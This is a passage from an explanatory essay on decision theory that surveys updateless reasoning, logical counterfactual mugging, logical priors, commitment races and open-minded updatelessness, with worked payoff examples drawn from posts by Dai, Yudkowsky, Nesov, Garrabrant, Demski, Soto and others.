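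- If they build timeless AIs: (0.4 + d) × $5 = $2 + d × $5
- If they build defectors: 0.4 × $6 + 0.6 × $1 = $3

Building timeless AIs is better only if d is above 20%. If d is 1%, a timeless AI gets $2.05 on average and a defector gets $3. Since nobody knows the real shares, Dai proposed programming an AI to estimate them and then decide what to turn itself into.

Dai soon added doubts of his own. Intuitions come from unconscious computations, which may resemble the undecided designers' explicit reasoning. The designers' decision could then be correlated, though imperfectly, with what other species find obvious, and more would depend on it than d indicates. Nobody had a formal theory of such correlations, so nobody could calculate their strength. Dai was also puzzled that whoever ended up building defectors would win, even if building them was the wrong decision. He recognised that a defector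 never does worse than a timeless AI in the same world, yet a world full of defectors does worse than a world full of timeless AIs. With these payoffs, each AI gets $1 in a world full of defectors, instead of $5.

Yudkowsky saw another problem with relying on being rare. A small group of like-minded agents loses little by defecting, because its choice is weak evidence about what anyone else will choose. But if all small groups reason this way, together they form one large group whose members reason alike, and their losses from defecting are no longer small.

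### Whether the gap matters for people

In a footnote to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied argues that the gap hardly matters for humans. An earlier predictor would matter only if it could have told in advance whether someone would make Schmied's general commitment or adopt functional decision theory, and the two are very similar. Yudkowsky objected in the comments on Schmied's Substack that a CDT agent's grand commitment produces only son of CDT, which loses every race to commit first, and Schmied replied with the footnote.

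That is a good reply about predictors, because if no earlier predictor could tell the two kinds of people apart, keeping the exception does no harm. But the copy that the engineer made at 6:00 caused trouble for son of CDT just by reasoning the same way, without predicting anyone. People may have counterparts like that too.

Oesterheld's proposal for cooperation across a very large universe depends on such counterparts. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world where little suffering remains. This person can advance that aim by one unit, or advance the aims of distant agents, who also value things like art and science, by 100 units. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art can relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little. If the two reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that the other will help. Neither can affect the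 other, so CDT gives them no reason to help.

The correlation need not be perfect. In the 20-player game, the other players' cooperation is worth up to $38 to an EDT agent, and defecting is worth $5. The agent should cooperate if doing so raises each other player's probability of cooperating by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for this kind of cooperation seldom hold between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

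A CDT agent's commitment does not extend to these distant agents, because they are not copies of its future self. Oesterheld allows a weaker form of cooperation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. When branches split off after a person makes the commitment, the versions of that person in those branches inherit it, so the commitment can influence what they do.

Schmied at first thought cooperation with distant agents was the only case in which humans face son of CDT's problem. A reader asked why such cooperation should require going back to a time long before the dilemma. The agents can't be sure of each other, the reader said, and each one's choice is some evidence about the other's, but EDT seems able to account for both facts. Schmied agreed, added that it was unclear how the case differed from a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, and concluded that humans do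 not face the problem at all.

This follows for people who reason evidentially, since they can cooperate with a distant counterpart without any commitment. It does not follow for people who accept CDT, because their commitment would leave out everyone they already resembled when they made it. A commenter on Substack argued similarly that it might matter a great deal to the future whether people make their commitments on causal or evidential grounds, because only evidential commitments would lead them to look for distant partners.

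Schmied answered that CDT would recommend this too if it used logical counterfactuals, which treat a choice much as Yudkowsky's timeless theory does. But an agent that used them would have cooperated with its 6:00 copy without rewriting itself, so it is not the kind of CDT agent that becomes son of CDT.

### Setting aside what one values

EDT agents can still lose the benefits of cooperation by learning too much. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who forecasts the 20-player game almost perfectly tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. A player who believes this gets little further evidence about the others from its own choice, so EDT recommends defecting, and nearly everyone does. If the players had bound themselves to cooperate before hearing the forecast, they would have had reason to expect a better forecast.

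Another of Schmied's readers applied a similar idea to what agents know about themselves. People base their beliefs about which values are common in the universe largely on observation, including of their own values. An agent that set this evidence aside might have no particular reason to think its own values were widespread, so it might give more weight to other values when it cooperates.

For example, suppose an agent's distant partners each care about either suffering or art. The agent initially considers every possible split equally likely, so it expects half of them to care about suffering. It then discovers that it cares about suffering. If it treats itself as a random member of the group, Bayes' rule raises the expected share to two thirds. It can carry out a project worth 3 units to each partner who cares about suffering, or one worth 4 units to each partner who cares about art.

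| Evidence the agent uses | Average value of the suffering project | Average value of the art project |
|---|---|---|
| Includes its own values | 2/3 × 3 = 2 | 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 |
| Sets its own values aside | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |

The agent therefore helps different partners depending on how much knowledge it sets aside, even though it could see that cooperating was worthwhile without reasoning from an earlier standpoint.

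Schmied granted that going this far back could change what cooperation requires, but objected that the agent is selective about what it sets aside. It sets aside its values and its whole civilization, yet keeps that civilization's physics findings about the size of the universe. If it set aside everything, it would not know whether it had any distant partners. Schmied preferred to ask directly what exists and what matters, but admitted to still being confused.

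An agent that goes back to its own first beliefs may be selective in the opposite way, because it may have known what it wanted from the start but learned only later how large the universe is.

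## Mathematical facts the agent already knows

An agent can be unsure of something even when it has all the evidence it needs. The 10,000th decimal digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but an agent that has not done the calculation can only guess whether the digit is odd or even. This is called logical uncertainty. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced Omega's coin with the parity of this digit, a variant known as logical counterfactual mugging. Omega reports that the digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over the $100 on an even digit.

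### Before and after the calculation

Suppose that at 7:00 the agent has not calculated the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely, and that Omega will read its code at 7:30. The entry "pay if the digit is even" is worth $4,950, the same as for a coin that has landed out of sight. Son of CDT and son of EDT both pay at noon, even if they have calculated the digit by then. If Omega read the code at 6:45 instead, son of CDT refuses and son of EDT pays, as they do with the coin.

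However, the agent can work out the digit just by thinking, unlike the result of a coin toss. If it does so while filling in its table, it will get 8 and write "refuse". If the successor works out its entries only when it needs them, it has to use the 7:00 probabilities and ignore any digits it has calculated since.

Omega's prediction must also be specified carefully. Imagine a program that pays only if it calculates that the digit is odd. If the digit is odd, Omega runs the program, sees it pay, and hands over $10,000. If the digit is even, the program keeps its $100. Nesov blocks this trick by having Omega perform "surgery" on the program, replacing the result of the calculation with "even" before running it. The program then refuses to pay and earns nothing.

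Readers asked how Omega could work out what an agent would do if 0 were odd. One concluded that the question has no objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega is built, and an agent that knew Omega's code would rewrite itself to get the reward. Nesov replied that knowing which small numbers are even affects far more of a mind than knowing one distant digit, so that knowledge would be harder to alter, but he expected the same idea to apply. Omega can avoid the difficulty by telling a copy of the agent that the digit is even and watching what it does, as long as the copy can't check.

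Suppose the engineer stored the digit in the agent's memory before switching it on. The agent has assigned zero probability to the digit being odd from its first moment, so a policy of paying has always been worth −$100 to it. No earlier version of the agent would have committed to paying, just as nobody would have in the blue-sky case.

But the remedy for the blue sky case fails here. The sky's colour is evidence, so an agent that judged by its ur-prior could still give heads a probability of one half. A digit of pi can be worked out without evidence. The ordinary laws of probability give every provable statement a probability of 1, so an ur-prior that obeys them already rules out an odd digit. Unlike a green sky, the branch in which Omega pays for an odd digit was never possible.

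### Worlds where the arithmetic is wrong

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) gives an argument for giving such branches weight anyway. It describes an AI that cannot calculate the digit but is writing a program that will be able to. Having the program pay amounts to taking a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, and the AI takes the bet. The program later proves that the digit is even and has to pay, although by then the request seems no more reasonable than a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4. To behave consistently, the program would need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after learning which ones are true.

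*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) looks for such a prior. Its agent should pay Omega but still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet on it. If the bet wins $10 for naming the parity correctly and loses $10 for getting it wrong, an agent that picks an answer using its early beliefs expects to break even. An agent that picks a program can choose "calculate the digit, then name its parity", which is sure to win $10. For the mugging, it can still choose "pay Omega regardless of the result". Wei Dai suggested choosing programs this way in 2011.

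The workshop's design gets its probabilities from mathematical theories that may contradict themselves, such as ordinary arithmetic with the added axiom that a certain digit is even. It draws random proofs from these theories and looks at what they imply about the agent's payoff. The agent can then reason from a false assumption about the digit without the contradiction making the reasoning useless. Its creators still have to supply the weights on the theories, so the agent inherits their ignorance as well as their aims.

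### Thinking a little, then thinking more

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant proposed getting the same effect from a limit on computing power. An agent is itself a computation, so it can't ignore the results of all computations when it chooses a policy, but it can ignore those too long for it to run. In his proposal, a version of the agent with very little computing power therefore chooses the policy, which specifies what to do for each possible result of the harder calculations. A later version with more computing power does those calculations and follows the policy.

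A rule of that kind is a program that runs the hard calculations and then produces the prescribed act. So the small agent is choosing what program to run once it has more resources, as an agent does when it writes its successor. Garrabrant concluded that being updateless about mathematics and being a successor are equivalent for an agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. The small agent still needs a decision theory to make the choice, so son of CDT and son of EDT remain different.

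Garrabrant was not happy with this, because predicting what a successor will do requires working out what another agent would turn itself into, and anyone with good reasons for liking the successor would presumably describe it directly. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied that trusting an agent's decisions means trusting its choice of successor too. He agreed that successors are unsatisfying to think about, but did not see why that should stop anyone from building the original agent.

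Christiano's reply is persuasive if the agent reasons well when it chooses its successor. In Garrabrant's proposal, however, a version of the agent that has hardly begun to think makes that choice. One might trust the decisions an agent makes after careful thought without trusting the ones it makes this early.

### How long to think before committing

The "earliest moment" is now a setting for how much the agent computes before it commits. Suppose its beliefs about the 10,000th digit develop like this as it thinks:

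| Thinking done before choosing a policy | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any, so beliefs are close to arbitrary | 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| Enough to see no reason to favor odd or even | 50% | $4,950 |
| Enough to calculate the digit | 0% | −$100 |

The agent pays only if it chooses its policy at the middle stage. The right stage also depends on the digit, because an agent may have calculated the 100th digit long before it calculates the 10,000th.

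Garrabrant planned to leave as a free parameter the stage at which to consult a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Demski worked through the idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). A brief run of the inductor selects a policy for using the results of a longer run, which handles several problems that had seemed to need updateless reasoning about mathematics. Demski did not think this gave the insight expected of a real solution, and the post leaves open how to choose a stage late enough to avoid the early chaos but early enough to avoid learning too much. Consulting the inductor at the very beginning won't work, because its first beliefs are too poor even to identify which facts would be better ignored. Demski and colleagues still called this kind of prior "terrible" in 2025.

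Human beings would face the same difficulty if they deferred to their first beliefs, because hardly anyone is born knowing any mathematical facts. A person could easily go back to a time before they knew the digit, but if they went back to the beginning, they would be deferring to an infant who doesn't know that 2 + 2 = 4.

The presence of other agents makes it even harder to choose how much computing an agent should do before it commits. Wei Dai, commenting on Garrabrant's proposal, warned that too little could lead to a terrible decision, while too much could lead the agent to learn facts that put it at a disadvantage in bargaining. If several people are building AIs, each has a reason to cut the initial thinking time below what would otherwise be best, because an AI that commits sooner may get others to adapt to its commitment instead of having to adapt to theirs. Dai expected a damaging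 arms race and did not know how to prevent it.

The game of Chicken shows how such a race can end. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Suppose a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 0, one who swerves while the other dares gets −1, and both get −10 if they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve in time, but a rival who knows this will dare, so the driver who waits gets −1. Committing early to dare is worth −10 times the probability that the other driver has done the same. If each thinks that probability is 5%, committing is worth −0.5, more than the −1 from waiting, so both commit and both get −10.

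### Revising a commitment made too early

A driver who commits in a hurry may also have overlooked a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers a driver, Alice, who has the payoffs above and faces a perfect predictor. The predictor moves first. It swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare regardless, and dares if it foresees that she would swerve, so Alice commits to daring. The predictor dares anyway, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and dare whatever she does.

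If Alice ignores the new possibility, she dares and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have had at the outset if she had thought of crazy predictors, then follows the best policy under that prior. If that prior gives a crazy predictor probability p, daring regardless is worth −10 × p and swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if p is above 1/10. She is still reasoning from the starting point, with a longer list of possibilities, rather than treating the predictor's move as evidence in the usual way.

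A normal predictor can exploit this by daring when it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version of Alice that refuses to revise her policy when doing so would let others exploit her. No version of Alice can always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that is best by the improved prior, and Macé and colleagues prefer the improved prior.

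The proposal helps with possibilities an agent had never conceived of, but leaves logical uncertainty for later work. An agent that calculates a digit of pi has usually already thought of the possible answers. It learns only which ones are false, so this kind of open-mindedness gives it no reason to revise its prior.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends the problem by having Omega return every week, always using the same coin flip or the same digit of pi. By the original prior, paying is as good a policy in the hundredth week as in the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 for the benefit of a branch that never existed, and Demski expects that many people who paid cheerfully at first would feel foolish by then.

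Demski's more general worry is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, but a broad prior contains many imaginary figures like No-mega, whose rewards can permanently determine what an updateless agent does. One remedy is to update the prior on each fact after a delay, so that the agent ignores the fact for a while but eventually acts on it. Such an agent would pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. An updateless critic can object that, by the original prior, stopping gives up $4,950 a week. Demski replies that this matters only if the original prior deserves trust, but does not insist that every agent must eventually update.

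The most recent version of the idea, *Geometric UDT* (2025), has the agent's hypotheses bargain with one another. In Demski's example, an AI must learn whether humans value rainbows or puppies, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Each hypothesis counts value both in the world where it is true and in the world where it is false. Making rainbows in both worlds therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 = 100. Making whatever humans turn out to value is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, so an ordinary updateless AI makes rainbows even after discovering that humans want puppies.

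The bargaining rule guarantees each hypothesis at least what it would get if the AI simply updated. The AI then looks for a policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that baseline. Making rainbows everywhere would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing, so the rule excludes it. One reader thought rainbows everywhere was the right answer, because neither hypothesis cared which world it was in. Demski answered that humans have true values, even if they can't yet state them, and that the bargain protects those values.

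The same guarantee makes it hard to justify paying Omega. If the hypotheses are "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even", paying costs the second one $100 and gains it nothing, so bargaining leads the AI to refuse. Demski noted in 2024 that the losing branch would need compensation from a larger deal. Bargaining also fails when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, since neither can gain without the other losing. The product is then zero for every acceptable policy, so the AI has no reason to prefer any of them to updating.

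### Whether any setting is free of cost

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argued in 2024 that these proposals face a trade-off that no design can remove. Letting its acts depend on a fact helps an agent respond to the world as it is. But it can also harm the agent, because others may predict the response and exploit it, or because it ends cooperation with the version of itself that would have learned the opposite. Learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use doesn't avoid the trade-off. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it is already open to these harms, and if it doesn't, the agent is still updateless.

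Yudkowsky replied that being updateless never requires an agent to stay ignorant. On his view, learning means responding to information as one's past self would have wanted, and information can harm such an agent only if somebody perversely punishes it for knowing. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the trade-off concerns which facts should affect its actions. The agent has to decide this using its prior, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may end up in conflict. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs would converge on the same degree of updatelessness.

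Yudkowsky's answer works well for coins, because an agent can choose its whole policy before looking at the coin and then look without risk. With mathematics, choosing a good policy takes calculation, and the agent learns something from each calculation before the policy is ready. Soto's trade-off is therefore hardest to avoid for agents with limited computing power, which includes any agent anyone could build.

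The agent can still lose little if it knows how Omega predicts. The forum author Diffractor gives an example in *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018). If a certain bit is 0, Omega will ask the agent for $1. If the bit is 1, Omega will pay the agent $2, but only if the agent would have handed over the dollar had the bit been 0. The agent can first look at a hint, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit 75% of the time.

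- Always pay: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50
- Pay only if the hint is 1: 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

The agent should look at the hint before choosing its policy if Omega keeps the hint fixed when it imagines the bit coming out differently. If Omega would change the hint too, the agent should choose first. So an agent should use everything that Omega holds fixed and ignore only what Omega varies. In the case of the digit of pi, the agent could keep its general knowledge of arithmetic and set aside only that digit. Demski and colleagues reached the same rule using a biased coin but had not found a way to make an agent with limited computing power follow it, partly because nobody has a clear account of what counts as an observation when the agent learns something by thinking.

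### Facts known from the start

An agent that has always known the digit might try to profit from that knowledge. If the digit is odd, it can adopt the policy "pay if the digit ever seems even", which costs it nothing and may earn $10,000. If the digit is even, it can refuse and keep its $100. Diffractor points out that this works only if Omega alters the digit after the agent has adopted its policy. If Omega imagines a digit that was even all along, it will conclude that the agent would have refused.

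The reward may also depend on how the agent does its arithmetic. Omega's surgery might alter an obvious calculation of pi but miss a disguised one, so two agents with the same policy could get different amounts. Diffractor considers such a test unfair and concludes that these problems are about influencing what the predictor computes and have little to do with caring about impossible worlds.

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny reaches a similar conclusion by elimination, finding that there may be no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts one knew from the start. Becoming a successor comes too late, because the agent already knows the fact by then. Stastny also thinks it makes no sense to care about the other branch, since that world couldn't exist. The possibility of being in a simulation gives the agent a reason only if Omega can deceive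 a copy of the agent about the digit, and Omega may not be able to do this for every fact.

A reader of Stastny's post suggested an indirect reason to pay. An agent that knows the digit is odd has no reason to take seriously a counterpart that "knows" it is even. But both might still want to cooperate with a third agent that doesn't know the digit and has to consider them both. This makes paying easier to understand, since agents that don't know the digit certainly exist. However, an agent that has always known the digit was never that third agent, so it needs a separate reason to care what the third agent would want.

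The workshop's logical prior would give an agent such a reason if the agent ought to defer to its creators. An engineer who had not calculated the digit would want the program to pay, even if the program has the answer in memory when it starts. This argument relies on a commitment the engineer could have built in but didn't, and it makes whether the program should pay depend on how much mathematics the engineer happened to know.

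Stastny allows for one exception that involves no impossible worlds. Omega might have chosen by chance which parity to ask on. If it tossed a coin, asking for money on even digits after heads and on odd digits after tails, then an agent that has always known the digit is 8 could still have been on the winning side. Before the toss, a policy of paying is again worth $4,950, and the uncertainty is about which parity Omega will ask on. An agent that judges by its ur-prior then has the same reason to pay as in the original game. If Omega would have asked on even digits regardless, the agent has no such reason, and Stastny's conclusion seems right.
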